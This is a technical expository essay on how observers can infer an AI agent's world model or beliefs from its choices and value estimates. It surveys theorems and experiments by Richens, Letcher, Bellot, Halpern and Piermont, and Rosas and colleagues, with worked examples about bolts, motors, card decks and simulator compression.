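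The drawback, as with the bet on the spark, is that the agent nearly always loses, so it is rarely rewarded for choosing well. The chance of 20 failures in a row is about 1 in 5,500, and the chance of 100 is about 2 in 10¹⁹. In the counting bet, by contrast, one side always has at least an even chance of winning. With long unbroken runs, it would also be hard to tell whether an agent had a low failure rate without reading its choices and already knowing p.

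### Counting the questions

The environment in the 20-state test has 2,000 transition probabilities. With N = 25 visits, the counting bet has 26 thresholds, from 0 to 25, so an observer who tries every threshold for each probability asks 52,000 questions. Bisection, which starts with the middle threshold and halves the remaining range after each answer, takes about five questions per probability, or about 10,000 in total. All the figures in this count come from arithmetic.

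A software agent can answer ten thousand questions quickly. The observer needs only its first action for each one, so at a tenth of a second per answer, they take about 17 minutes in total.

Bisection relies on the agent's answers being reasonably consistent. Some inconsistency near the switch is harmless, because bisection still ends at two neighbouring thresholds between which the agent changed sides, and the error bound requires nothing more. A mistake far from the switch does more damage. If the robot wrongly bets on "more than 12" in the first question about the bolt, the observer never tests a threshold below 12, and the estimate is 0.52 instead of something near 0.35. The agents in the 20-state test failed some goals completely, so an observer of similar agents would benefit from trying more thresholds than bisection requires.

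Agents that randomise require even more questions. If the agent picks the more likely side 70% of the time and the observer sees only its actions, asking each question 25 times and taking the majority answer raises the total to 250,000. About 2% of the resulting answers are still wrong.

The number of states is a much bigger problem. A plant with 30 valves, each open or closed, has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. With five actions, it has about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ transition probabilities. An observer who asked one question about each, at a million questions a second, would need about 180,000 years.

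Most plants have structure that would reduce the number of probabilities needed. If each valve's next position depended only on the action and on three valves, 30 × 5 × 8 = 1,200 probabilities would describe the whole plant. But the observer would have to know which valves affect which, and that is part of what a world model is supposed to reveal.

### Using value estimates instead of choices

An agent's choice shows only which of two numbers is larger, while the method of Letcher and colleagues uses the numbers themselves, taken from the agent's value estimates. They calculate that the choice-based theorem requires competence at a number of goals equal to the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the 20-state environment at depth 51, that is 102,000 goals, compared with at most 20 for their own method.

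Write Q(s,a,g) for the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Write r(s',g) for the reward for arriving in state s', and V(s',g) for the value of being there, which is the average of Q over the actions the agent's policy would take. A discount factor γ, below 1, reduces the value of rewards that come later. Consistent values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × [ r(s',g) + γV(s',g) ], summed over all s'

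Value-based training looks for values that satisfy this equation, given experience of the environment. Letcher and colleagues keep the values fixed and solve for P. The observer can calculate everything in the square brackets from the agent's values, its policy and the rewards. Call this quantity M(g,s'), the worth of landing in s' under goal g. Put these worths in a table M with a row for each goal and a column for each state, and the equations for one state and action become

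MP = Q

P lists the transition probabilities, one per next state, and Q lists the values, one per goal. If the number of independent rows in M equals the number of states, the only solution is P = M⁻¹Q. If there are more goals than states, a generalised inverse replaces M⁻¹.

With two outcomes, the observer can calculate the robot's probability directly, without searching for a switch. Suppose that, for some goal, a free bolt is worth 0.9 to the robot and a seized one 0.5, and the robot values turning the bolt at 0.64. Then the probability it gives to the bolt being free is P = (0.64 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.35.

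An error in a value changes the estimate of P more when the outcomes are closer in value. If the robot's value for turning the bolt is off by 0.02, the estimate of P moves by 0.05. If the two outcomes were worth 0.52 and 0.50, the same error would move it by 1. Inconsistent values can even produce negative "probabilities" unless the observer restricts the search to valid probabilities.

The number of goals required depends on how many outcomes an action can have. For 20 states and almost any choice of rewards, the results of Letcher and colleagues give:

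| What an action can lead to | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| One certain state | 1 |
| At most 5 states, which the observer knows | 4 |
| At most 5 states, which the observer doesn't know | 9 |
| Any of the 20 states | 20 |

"Almost any" leaves out some natural rewards. In a maze with a single reward at the exit, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the observer can't tell which of them a move leads to. Adding a little random noise to the rewards removes such ties. More information about a single goal can't always replace more goals. For any number of states from four up, Letcher and colleagues construct environments in which no single goal determines P, even if the observer has the values for every policy and every discount factor.

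The guarantee requires further conditions in continuous environments. With the all-or-nothing rewards common in robotics, the goals must cover the whole space. If outcomes are also random, the agent must use the same policy for every goal.

The experiment with Reacher, the simulated arm, was far outside that guarantee. Each of the agent's four goals was to bring its fingertip to within 0.2 of one fixed point. The agent's value estimates were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57 against the true values, but the model recovered from them had an error of 0.00012 on the same kind of measure.

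A model can be more accurate than the values it is calculated from because some errors cancel. If all three numbers in the bolt example were 20% too high, the calculation would be (0.768 − 0.6)/(1.08 − 0.6), which is still 0.35. Something similar may have happened in Reacher, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

The rank correlation of 0.98 between performance and model accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 0.99) comes from agents whose networks Letcher and colleagues varied in width and depth, with ten agents of each size. The relationship is very close, but the experiment used one simulated arm and varied only network size. Larger networks could improve both performance and model accuracy without either causing the other.

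A second experiment used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. One agent was trained on four target positions and another on four target speeds. Their recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. So agents with different goals can learn nearly the same model, including the same mistakes. The mistakes might also come from the recovery method, which was the same for both agents.

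The method doesn't cover partially observable environments, and Letcher and colleagues haven't tested it on very large finite-state environments. It could still need up to a billion goals for a plant with 30 valves.

### Asking only some questions

An evaluator may not need the whole table of probabilities to decide whether to let a robot into the plant. It might be enough to know whether the robot can predict what happens behind a cover, notice when a valve starts to behave differently, and bring the pumps into a required configuration.

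*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen et al., 2025) proposes a test of this kind, called WorldTest. The agent first explores an environment without rewards or a time limit, and can reset it at any time. It knows what type of task will follow but not the details. It then acts in a modified version of the environment, or in the same one with a new objective, and is scored only on its behaviour. The evaluator doesn't need access to the agent's network or value estimates, so people can take the same test.

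AutumnBench, their implementation, has 43 small grid worlds. In one, the agent moves a probe in search of hidden treasure, guided by a bar that gives a noisy reading of the distance to the nearest piece. In 17 of the worlds, the same action in the same state can have different results. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- **Masked-frame prediction:** the agent watches a sequence with parts covered up and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
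- **Change detection:** one rule changes during the test, and the agent has to say when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an answer well before the change.
- **Planning:** the agent has to bring part of the grid into a target configuration, without resets.

Warrier and colleagues gave the tasks to 517 people and five AI models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than the models in every environment and on every type of task. They came close to the best possible scores, while the models often failed. More expensive models did better in 25 of the environments, but in the other 18 the scores didn't rise steadily with cost.

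The comparison favours people because the "human" score is the 80th percentile of about 20 people's results on each problem, while each model had one attempt. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because some participants made little effort. The models' scores also varied with the wording of the instructions, although the gap stayed large in every version tried. All five models date from 2025, so the results don't show how current systems would perform.

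The models also explored differently from people, who reset the environment at least once in every world and then often repeated much of what they had done before, as if checking a guess. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people use resets as experiments, but say further tests are needed to show that this is why people score higher. In masked-frame prediction, models often noticed that the test contradicted the rules they had inferred earlier, but still answered by the old rules.

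A low score doesn't show which part of an agent's model is wrong, or even that the model is wrong. Warrier and colleagues built a reference agent with access to the true program behind each world. On planning tasks it searched at most ten steps ahead, so it could fail on a longer problem despite having a perfect model. Comparing results across tasks helps identify the cause of a failure. For example, an agent that fails at planning but predicts masked frames well in the same world probably has a usable model and plans badly.

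Testing selected questions takes far less work than recovering a whole model, but the evaluator has to know the right answers. That is easy in a grid world the evaluator wrote, but when the robot understands a plant better than its supervisors do, there may be nobody who can check its answers.

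## Whether the recovered model is what the agent believes

An observer who recovers a probability of 0.35 from a competent robot's bets has learned something about the bolt. Richens and colleagues don't make the further claim that the robot believes the bolt comes free 35% of the time. They also don't claim that the agent plans with the recovered probabilities, or make any deeper claim about what it knows.

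### Competent in the world, or consistent with a model

Suppose the robot learned on newer bolts and estimates that each turn has a 0.6 chance of working, when the true chance is 0.35. In the bet on 20 visits, it bets on "more than k" up to k = 11 and switches at k = 12, so the procedure returns 12/20 = 0.60. An observer who assumed the robot was competent would report that the bolt comes free 60% of the time.

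This doesn't contradict the theorem. At k = 11, the robot bets on a side that wins with probability 0.02, while the other wins with probability 0.98. Its failure rate δ on that bet is about 0.98, which makes the error bound about 0.75. An estimate of 0.60 is well within that bound. The observer wrongly assumed a low δ.

Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure recovers the robot's own model if the observer assumes something else. The original assumption compares the agent's real chance of success with the best real chance. The new one uses the chances that the agent's own model, M, assigns:

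P_M(success with the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best P_M(success with any policy)

The proof does not require the probabilities to describe a real plant, so the error bound now applies to the probabilities in M (which must meet the same conditions, such as every state being reachable). If δ is zero, the switch at 12 puts the robot's belief between about 0.57 and 0.62. The failure rate now measures how far the robot falls short when judged by its own beliefs, for example because it plans imperfectly.

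The new assumption presupposes that the agent has a world model, so the procedure can't be used as evidence that it has one. Like the original assumption, it also requires the agent to pursue the goal it is given. A robot that always beeps, whatever it is asked to do, appears to bet on "at most k" at every k, even k = 0, so the procedure returns a probability of 0. A robot convinced that the bolt never moves would behave the same way.

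The observer can expose the beeping robot by swapping the signals, so that a beep now means "more than k". The robot then appears to believe that the bolt always comes free. No single model makes both sets of answers reasonable, so the robot can't be nearly consistent with any model. The assumption covers every goal up to a given depth, so the observer has many chances to catch a violation, though nobody could check every goal.

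If a robot is both competent in the plant and nearly consistent with its own model, the estimate must be close to both the true probability and the robot's belief, so the belief is roughly true. An observer who is sure only that the robot is consistent has to try the bolt to find out whether its belief about the bolt is true.

### Beliefs fitted to preferences

Economists and statisticians inferred beliefs from choices long before anyone tried it on neural networks. The best-known result is the representation theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage considered a person who ranks *acts*, each of which gives an outcome for every possible state of the world, such as "a prize if the bolt comes free, and nothing if it doesn't". The ranking must satisfy several axioms, one of which is that the person compares two acts only on the states where their outcomes differ.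 If all the axioms hold, there is exactly one set of probabilities that, combined with a utility function that scores the outcomes, gives the preferred act the higher expected utility in every comparison. For example, someone who would rather win the prize if the bolt comes free than enter a lottery with a 50% chance of the same prize, but would prefer a lottery with a 70% chance to either, must think the probability that the bolt comes free is between 50% and 70%.

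In *Subjective Causality* (2024), Halpern and Piermont do something similar for beliefs about cause and effect. Their decision maker ranks *interventions*, which set variables to chosen values, sometimes only if a condition holds ("if the gauge reads above 5, close the valve"). A robot that thinks closing a valve stops a pump should be indifferent between just closing the valve and also switching off the pump, because the extra step adds nothing. An observer can work out from many such indifferences which variables the robot thinks affect which others, and how.

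Halpern and Piermont list five axioms for these rankings, including that setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing and that causes must not run in a circle. They prove that a ranking satisfies all five exactly when it can be reproduced by a causal model, probabilities for outside factors and a utility function together. The decision maker may be unsure about the outside factors but not about the causal equations. Savage's framework separates the uncertain states from the outcomes the decision maker cares about. Here, the decision maker can care directly about what an intervention brings about, as a government does when it sets policy.

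The causal model isn't always unique. A robot that doesn't care whether the pump runs will be indifferent about switching it off, even if it thinks the valve and the pump are unrelated. Halpern and Piermont show that the observer can identify the model only when such indifference never arises, so that each intervention singles out one value for every other variable. Schenone's *Causality* (2018) gives axioms in Savage's style under which preferences determine a unique graph of causes and effects. Such a graph contains less than Halpern and Piermont's equations, which also describe how each effect depends on its causes.

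Such theorems are awkward to apply to AI systems because they require a full ranking of the options, while a policy shows only the top choice. Richens and colleagues add that most current systems don't satisfy the axioms. Their own version requires only that choices be roughly consistent with a model.

They also object that a fitted belief may not reflect anything the agent has learned. Take a robot that has learned nothing and picks each action by rolling a die. An observer can suppose that the robot believes all actions have the same effects. Every action then has the same expected utility, so rolling a die maximises it as well as any other method. The observer can also suppose that the robot values all outcomes equally, in which case its beliefs could be anything. Both accounts fit the behaviour perfectly.

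The consistency assumption of Richens and colleagues rules out the die-rolling robot because the observer sets the goals. One permitted goal is "beep now". Under any model that lets the robot beep, the best possible chance of achieving this goal is 1, but a robot that chooses among six actions by rolling a die achieves it only one time in six. Its failure rate is therefore at least 5/6 under any such model.

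### The good regulator theorem

The proof of the good regulator theorem falls well short of showing that controllers must contain models, though people still cite the theorem as evidence that they must. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". In its setting, a regulator responds to a system's state with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the outcome has low entropy, meaning it is nearly always the same.

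Suppose a regulator heats a room with a steam valve. On cold days it sometimes opens the valve, which brings the room to 20°C, and sometimes leaves it shut, which leaves the room at 10°C. If 20°C is the more common outcome over all days, the regulator can lower the entropy of the outcomes by always opening the valve on cold days. By the same reasoning, an optimal regulator never mixes actions that have different outcomes in the same state. It might still mix actions that have the same outcome, but this achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because it maps the system's states to actions.

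The rule "open when cold, shut when warm" doesn't predict anything. It would work equally well in a room where the valve heats the air to 25°C and warm days also end at 25°C, so nobody could work out the valve's effect from the rule. The regulator in the theorem also receives the system's state directly as input, so it has nothing to infer. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good control, since a regulator that leaves the room at 10°C every day has a perfectly predictable outcome.

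*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts the stronger reading, that the theorem establishes the presence of an internal model, even though it rejects attempts to use the theorem as evidence of machine consciousness.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that Conant and Ashby's proof covers only good regulators that aren't needlessly complex, although its title refers to every good regulator. The 2025 paper offers a replacement for deterministic systems that covers all regulators, including ones that see only part of their surroundings. An observer first decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the observer can find a set of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

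For each internal state of the agent, the observer can then list the environment states paired with it in the set and treat this list as what the agent believes possible. When the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, the agent and environment move to another pair in the set. The true environment state is therefore always on the agent's current list, and in this sense the agent updates its beliefs correctly.

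The list may contain every environment state. This is how Virgo and colleagues explain simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. The robots do have a model, on this account, but it is trivial. Virgo and colleagues also acknowledge that an observer who chose a different set would attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Their theorem is more convincing than the original. It gives an observer a consistent way to talk about an agent's beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can predict what its actions will do.

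### Two stories about one motor

An observer may know that a robot's beliefs about its plant are true and still not know what the robot would do if the plant changed. Suppose a motor runs hot on half of all shifts, vibrates on half, and does both or neither on 90%. It then does both on 45% of shifts, neither on 45%, and only one on the remaining 10%. Let X = 1 when the motor is hot and Y = 1 when it vibrates.

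Perhaps heat loosens the bearings, so that X causes Y. If a technician then heats the motor on purpose, it will vibrate with probability 0.9. Or perhaps vibration heats the motor through friction, so that Y causes X. Heating the motor then leaves the probability of vibration at 0.5. Both explanations predict the same percentages in the shift records, so we can't tell from the records which is right, however many there are.

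The transition probabilities that an observer recovers from the robot's choices are also the same in both stories, as long as none of the robot's actions heats or shakes the motor. If the robot had a heater, the effect of using it would be one of those probabilities, so the observer could recover that effect too.

### Predicting an agent in a changed environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can still predict in such cases. They generously assume that the AI system behaves as if it had a causal model and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. In the model, each variable depends on its causes and on some hidden factors. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment are exactly right.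 The observer knows the utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and has unlimited data on what follows each decision.

Now someone forces a variable Z to a value z, and the AI knows about it. Bellot and colleagues work out the range of expected utilities that the AI might assign to a decision d. The argument divides the cases into two groups:

- In some cases Z would have had the value z anyway. Forcing it changes nothing, so the training data show the utility. For a utility that is either 0 or 1, these cases contribute P_d(Z = z, Y = 1), where Y is now the utility and P_d gives the probabilities under decision d.
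- In the other cases, a share 1 − P_d(z) of the total, Z would have had a different value. The data contain nothing about what would happen to these cases with Z at z, so the AI might expect a utility of 0 in all of them, or 1 in all of them, or anything between.

The expected utility of d therefore lies between P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) and P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d(z). If a decision's upper limit is below the lower limit of some alternative, an observer can be sure that the AI won't choose that decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that no better test exists under these assumptions. Whenever the ranges overlap, there are two causal models that fit all the data but favour different decisions.

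If the AI also observes some context c before it decides, the lower limit becomes

E_d[Y | c, z] × P_d(c, z) / ( P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z) )

where E_d[Y | c, z] is the average utility among the cases with that context and Z = z. The divisor is the largest share of cases that could show c after the change. The upper limit is the same fraction with 1 − P_d(z) added to the top.

The two stories about the motor are an example. The chance that a deliberately heated motor vibrates lies between 0.45 and 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, a range that includes both 0.9 and 0.5.

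Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The table below shows five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. Some patients have controlled blood pressure (Z = 1) and others don't.

| Patient type | Blood pressure controlled | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | fails | works |
| 2 | no | fails | works |
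| 3 | no | works | fails |
| 4 | yes | works | works |
| 5 | no | fails | fails |

In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug that controls everyone's blood pressure. The second drug makes no difference for types 1 and 4. Treatment 1 works for both types, and treatment 0 for only one. The other three types, who make up 60% of patients, could respond in any way. The AI might therefore expect treatment 1 to work for 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. Its preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could range from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

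For example, two models can both fit all the training data but differ about patients on the second drug. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI with the second model would switch to treatment 0, and someone who had only watched it prescribe could not have predicted the switch.

In this example, better results for treatment 1 wouldn't have let the observer rule out treatment 0. That requires two shares to add up to more than 1: the share of patients who have controlled blood pressure and do well on treatment 1, and the share who have it and do badly on treatment 0. When treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, neither share can be larger than the share of patients with controlled blood pressure. So the observer can't rule out anything unless blood pressure was controlled in more than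 half of the training cases, and here it was controlled in 40%.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. When Bellot and colleagues let the AI's beliefs about the training environment be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), the lowest possible preference for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any preference. Data from several environments narrow the range.

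Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the training environment. An example is its belief about whether a patient would have done better as a member of a different demographic group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is consistent both with the AI believing that the change would make no difference and with it believing that the change would make a large one.

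The negative results are more robust than the guarantees. If an observer can't predict a perfectly rational AI that is exactly right about its training environment, weaker assumptions won't make the task easier. A guarantee that the AI will *not* make a particular decision fails if the AI doesn't maximise expected utility, or if it pursues a different utility from the one the observer measured. Bellot and colleagues mention systems trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever the expected benefit, and the predictions would fail for these systems.

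### Why adapting requires causal knowledge

An observer can learn more by telling the agent about changes and watching how it responds. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses this method to prove that adaptable agents must have a causal model. The agents in the proof make a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as a prediction or a diagnosis. The proof works by gradually changing the environment and finding the point at which the agent's decision changes, much like the search for the switch in the bet on the bolt.

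Suppose the robot in the motor example can't see or feel the motor, and scores 1 for correctly predicting whether it vibrates. The observer tells the robot that a technician will heat the motor with probability q, and will otherwise clamp it to stop it vibrating. If heat causes vibration, the motor vibrates with probability 0.9q, so an optimal robot starts to predict vibration once q passes 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If vibration causes heat, the probability is 0.5q, which never exceeds one half, so the robot has no reason to predict vibration at any q. The observer can calculate the effect of heating the motor by dividing 0.5 by the q at which the robot switches.

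Here the robot has to know which story is true. A robot that knew only the shift records would have to guess, and a wrong guess would lower its expected score by up to 0.8 when q = 1 and heat causes vibration.

Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all environments, the optimal decisions under all mixtures of such changes determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

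Agents that aren't optimal reveal an approximate model. Richens and Everitt measure the shortfall as a difference in expected utility instead of a ratio, and when the shortfall is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. A robot that may lose up to 0.05 per prediction could switch anywhere between q = 0.53 and q = 0.58, which puts the effect of heating the motor between about 0.86 and 0.95. Errors of this size can hide weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also recovered causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with only two binary hidden variables.

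Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change. The information needed to adapt well is therefore equivalent to an accurate causal model. They conclude that people could extract an understandable causal model from any sufficiently robust controller, even one operating a system that nobody understands. That would be very useful, but the theorem applies only to agents that perform well under changes to every relevant variable, alone and in combination, and few agents come close to this. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have part of the causal model, but they leave open which part.

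As with the bolt, a switch in the wrong place can also reveal a mistaken belief. A robot that wrongly thought heat caused vibration would start to predict vibration at q = 0.56, and an observer who knew the robot was acting on its own model could infer the mistake from that switch.

### Agents that know more than they show

Besides crediting an agent with beliefs it doesn't have, researchers can underestimate what it believes if it plans badly.

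Suppose a robot holds the correct probability for the bolt, 0.35, but can only work out bets of up to five visits. In a five-visit bet it switches at k = 2, so the observer can infer that its probability is between 0.31 and 0.50. If its answers to longer bets are haphazard, the observer can't narrow that range with counting bets, and may conclude that the robot has only a rough estimate for the bolt.

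A systematic shortcut is worse because the observer can mistake it for a belief. Suppose that for longer bets the robot uses a rule of thumb and switches at half the number of visits. In the 20-visit bet it switches at k = 10, so the procedure returns 0.50. The five-visit bet doesn't reveal the error, because a robot that believed the probability was 0.49 and planned perfectly would also switch at 2 in the five-visit bet and at 10 in the 20-visit bet. The observer would conclude that the robot plans well and is wrong about the bolt, when in fact it plans badly and is right about the bolt.

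A different easy question separates the two. The observer can offer the robot a choice between one success and two failures in a row. If the probability of success is 0.35, two failures have a probability of 0.42 and are the better option. If it is 0.49, they have a probability of only 0.26, and the single success is better. The robot that knows the bolt will aim for the failures. The bet is short enough for the robot to work out, so its choice reflects what it knows.

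The mistake matters in practice because retraining on corroded bolts would not help a robot that already has the right probability. The 20-state test can't show how common the mistake is, because none of its agents planned badly. For some agents, there may be no question easy enough to separate knowledge from planning. Richens and colleagues suggest that probing the network's activations might work in those cases, where the agent's choices reveal too little.

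## Shrinking a test environment to what the agent can notice

If an evaluator can't tell from a robot's past choices what it would do in a changed plant, the evaluator can put the robot in a simulated plant and watch. This simulator is the evaluator's own world model, and it can be very large. The plant with 30 valves has about a billion states, not counting the bolts, the corridors or the engineer. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how far an evaluator can shrink such a simulator before the agent can notice.

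The paper's title comes from an old thought experiment in which a computer reads the signals leaving a brain in a vat and feeds plausible signals back, so the brain can't tell that it has no body. A robot is in a similar position because its only contact with the plant is through its actions and sensors. A simulator that returns the right sensor readings for the robot's actions can leave out everything else, such as the paint on the far side of a wall.

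### The agent's side of the plant

Rosas and colleagues call the part that matters the *interface*. It consists of the probabilities

p(y₀, …, y_t | a₀, …, a_t)

for sequences of every length, where a₀, …, a_t are the agent's actions and y₀, …, y_t the outcomes that reach it. An outcome can include a reward as well as a sensor reading. The only restriction is that later actions can't change the probabilities of earlier outcomes.

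Two simulators with the same interface give an agent the same test. The agent chooses each action from what it has done and seen so far, perhaps with some randomness of its own, and both simulators then give each possible outcome the same probability. Any course the test could take is therefore as likely in one simulator as in the other, however clever the agent is. The evaluator can shrink a simulator once and test many agents in it, without knowing anything about their networks or policies.

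The guarantee only compares the small simulator with the large one, so the small one keeps any sim-to-real gap that the large one had.

### Machines with memory

A computer can't store an interface as a list, because the list never ends. It needs a machine that produces the outcomes one at a time. Rosas and colleagues use *transducers*, which have a set of memory states. In memory state s, the transducer takes in an action a, then draws an outcome y and a new memory state s′ together, with probability κ(y, s′|a, s). With a starting distribution p(s₀), this generates the interface

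p(y₀, …, y_t | a₀, …, a_t) = Σ p(s₀) κ(y₀, s₁|a₀, s₀) κ(y₁, s₂|a₁, s₁) … κ(y_t, s_{t+1}|a_t, s_t)

where the sum runs over all sequences of memory states.

A transducer for the seized bolt could have two memory states, "seized" and "free", with κ(moves, free | turn, seized) = 0.35. The chance that a seized bolt stays stuck for two turns and moves on the third is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.15.

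The memory states appear only inside the sum, so very different machines can have the same totals. An evaluator could split "seized" into "seized by rust" and "seized by paint", and if the bolt comes free with probability 0.35 either way, no agent could notice the difference. So an evaluator with one working simulator has no reason to think it is the only one, or the smallest.

Rosas and colleagues prove that every interface has at least one transducer by constructing a machine whose memory state is the complete list of past actions and outcomes. To find the chance of a particular next outcome, the machine divides the probability of the list including that outcome by the probability of the list so far. It then adds the latest action and outcome to its memory. They compare the machine to Funes, the Jorge Luis Borges character who cannot forget anything. With two actions and two outcomes, there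 are about a trillion possible lists after 20 steps, and the number quadruples with every further step.

### A deck seen only by colour

Most of that history is usually irrelevant. Imagine a robot with an ordinary deck of 52 cards and a sensor that detects only their colour. It can deal the top card, which then stays on the table, or gather up all the cards and shuffle them. If it tries to deal from an empty deck, it sees no card.

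A simulator that tracks individual cards has to cover all 52! (about 8 × 10⁶⁷) orders of the full deck. But to predict only the colours, a simulator just has to track how many red and how many black cards the robot has dealt since the last shuffle. After r red and b black cards, the next one is red with probability (26 − r)/(52 − r − b). Each count runs from 0 to 26, so there are 27² = 729 pairs of counts, and a transducer with 729 memory states generates the whole interface.

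No model can have fewer states, because each pair can pass a test that no other pair can. If three red and two black cards remain, the robot might deal three reds, then two blacks, then find the deck empty. No other pair can produce that result.

A small change in how the robot handles the deck can greatly increase the number of states an exact model needs. In Rosas and colleagues' example, the robot puts the top card at the back of the deck instead of on the table, and they describe the two counts as all the information it needs. This is true only for the first 52 moves. After that, if the deck isn't shuffled, the colours repeat in the same order, so the robot can predict every card if it remembers the order, which the counts don't record. An exact model of that deck needs a state for each of the roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ possible orders of the colours.

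### Merging states that behave alike

An evaluator can work out the answer for the deck with a little thought, but needs a procedure for a plant. The standard one is *bisimulation*, which merges memory states that behave identically from then on. Two states belong in the same group if, for every action, they have the same chance of producing each outcome and moving to each group. A computer can find the groups by first putting together all states with the same chances for the next outcome. It then splits any group whose members differ in where they lead, and repeats until no group needs splitting.

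Suppose 10 of the plant's 30 valves are in a sealed section that the robot can't sense or affect, and that has no influence on the rest of the plant. Bisimulation then merges each group of 1,024 states into one, which reduces the billion states to about a million.

A test for whether two states can be merged must compare the outcome and the next group together. For example, two states might each show red or black with equal probability and move to group 1 or group 2 with equal probability. The first moves to group 1 after red and group 2 after black, and the second does the reverse. The separate probabilities match, but the states give different probabilities for sequences of colours, so merging them would change the interface. In *AI in a vat*, the formal definition of bisimulation requires only that the separate probabilities match, but the proof that merging is safe relies on the joint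 probabilities matching.

The size of the model that bisimulation produces depends on the model it starts from. If the evaluator applies it to the simulator that tracks every card, it discards suits and numbers but keeps the order of the colours. That leaves about 2 × 10¹⁵ states, counting partly dealt decks, and no two of them can merge because any two orders differ in some card that the robot would see. If the evaluator starts from the complete list of what the robot has done and seen, all lists with the same counts merge, leaving 729 states. This smaller model is the deck's ε-transducer, the smallest model whose state follows from past actions and outcomes alone. An evaluator who has merged every state that can be merged may therefore still have a simulator trillions of times larger than necessary.

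### Redundancy that merging misses

Rosas and colleagues look for further redundancy by comparing the predictions of whole sets of states. For a sequence h of actions and outcomes, they define a vector w(h) with one entry per memory state:

w(h)_k = P(the outcomes in h | the actions in h, starting in state s_k)

If these vectors are the columns of a table, each row contains everything that one memory state predicts. The *canonical dimension* d is the rank of this table, the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the others. The table has infinitely many columns, but *On the Theory of Stochastic Automata* (Cakir, Saleemi and Zimmermann, 2021) shows that for a machine with n states, sequences of up to n − 1 steps are enough to find d.

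Bisimulation can only remove a row that is identical to another. For example, suppose a box with a button and a lamp has three states. In one state the lamp always lights up green, and in another it always lights up red. In the third, "new", the first press of the button permanently sets the colour to green or red with equal probability. All three rows differ, so bisimulation merges nothing. But the row for "new" is the average of the other two, so d is 2, and the evaluator can delete "new" and choose between the other two states with a fair coin toss. Cakir and colleagues prove that one machine can replace another whenever each state of the second gives the same predictions as some mixture of states of the first.

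Theorem 1 of *AI in a vat* gives a test for when to stop shrinking the environment. If a transducer with n memory states has d = n, no transducer with fewer states can generate the same interface.

The theorem needs a condition on where the machine starts. Rosas and colleagues take the proof from Cakir and colleagues, who count two machines as equivalent only if they can match each other from every possible starting distribution. In the simulator that tracks the order of the colours, every state has a test that only it passes, so d equals the number of states, about 2 × 10¹⁵. Without the condition, the theorem would rule out any smaller simulator, yet 729 states are enough for a robot that starts with a shuffled deck. An evaluator who wanted to start some tests with a stacked deck would need the full simulator.

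To find the smallest model for a fixed start, the evaluator has to consider both what each state predicts and which mixtures of states the agent's experience can lead to. One way to do this is to make a table with a row for each possible past and a column for each possible future. The model needs at least as many states as the rank of this table, which is 729 for the deck.

### A machine with two bits

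The lamp's redundant state was a mixture of the others, so it was easy to remove. Some redundancy is harder to remove, as in an invented machine that holds two bits, A and B, which both start at 0. An agent can ask for either bit. The machine returns that bit and leaves it unchanged, but replaces the other with the result of a fair coin toss.

There are four memory states, and the table shows the chance of each first answer. In "01", A is 0 and B is 1.

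| State | A gives 0 | A gives 1 | B gives 0 | B gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

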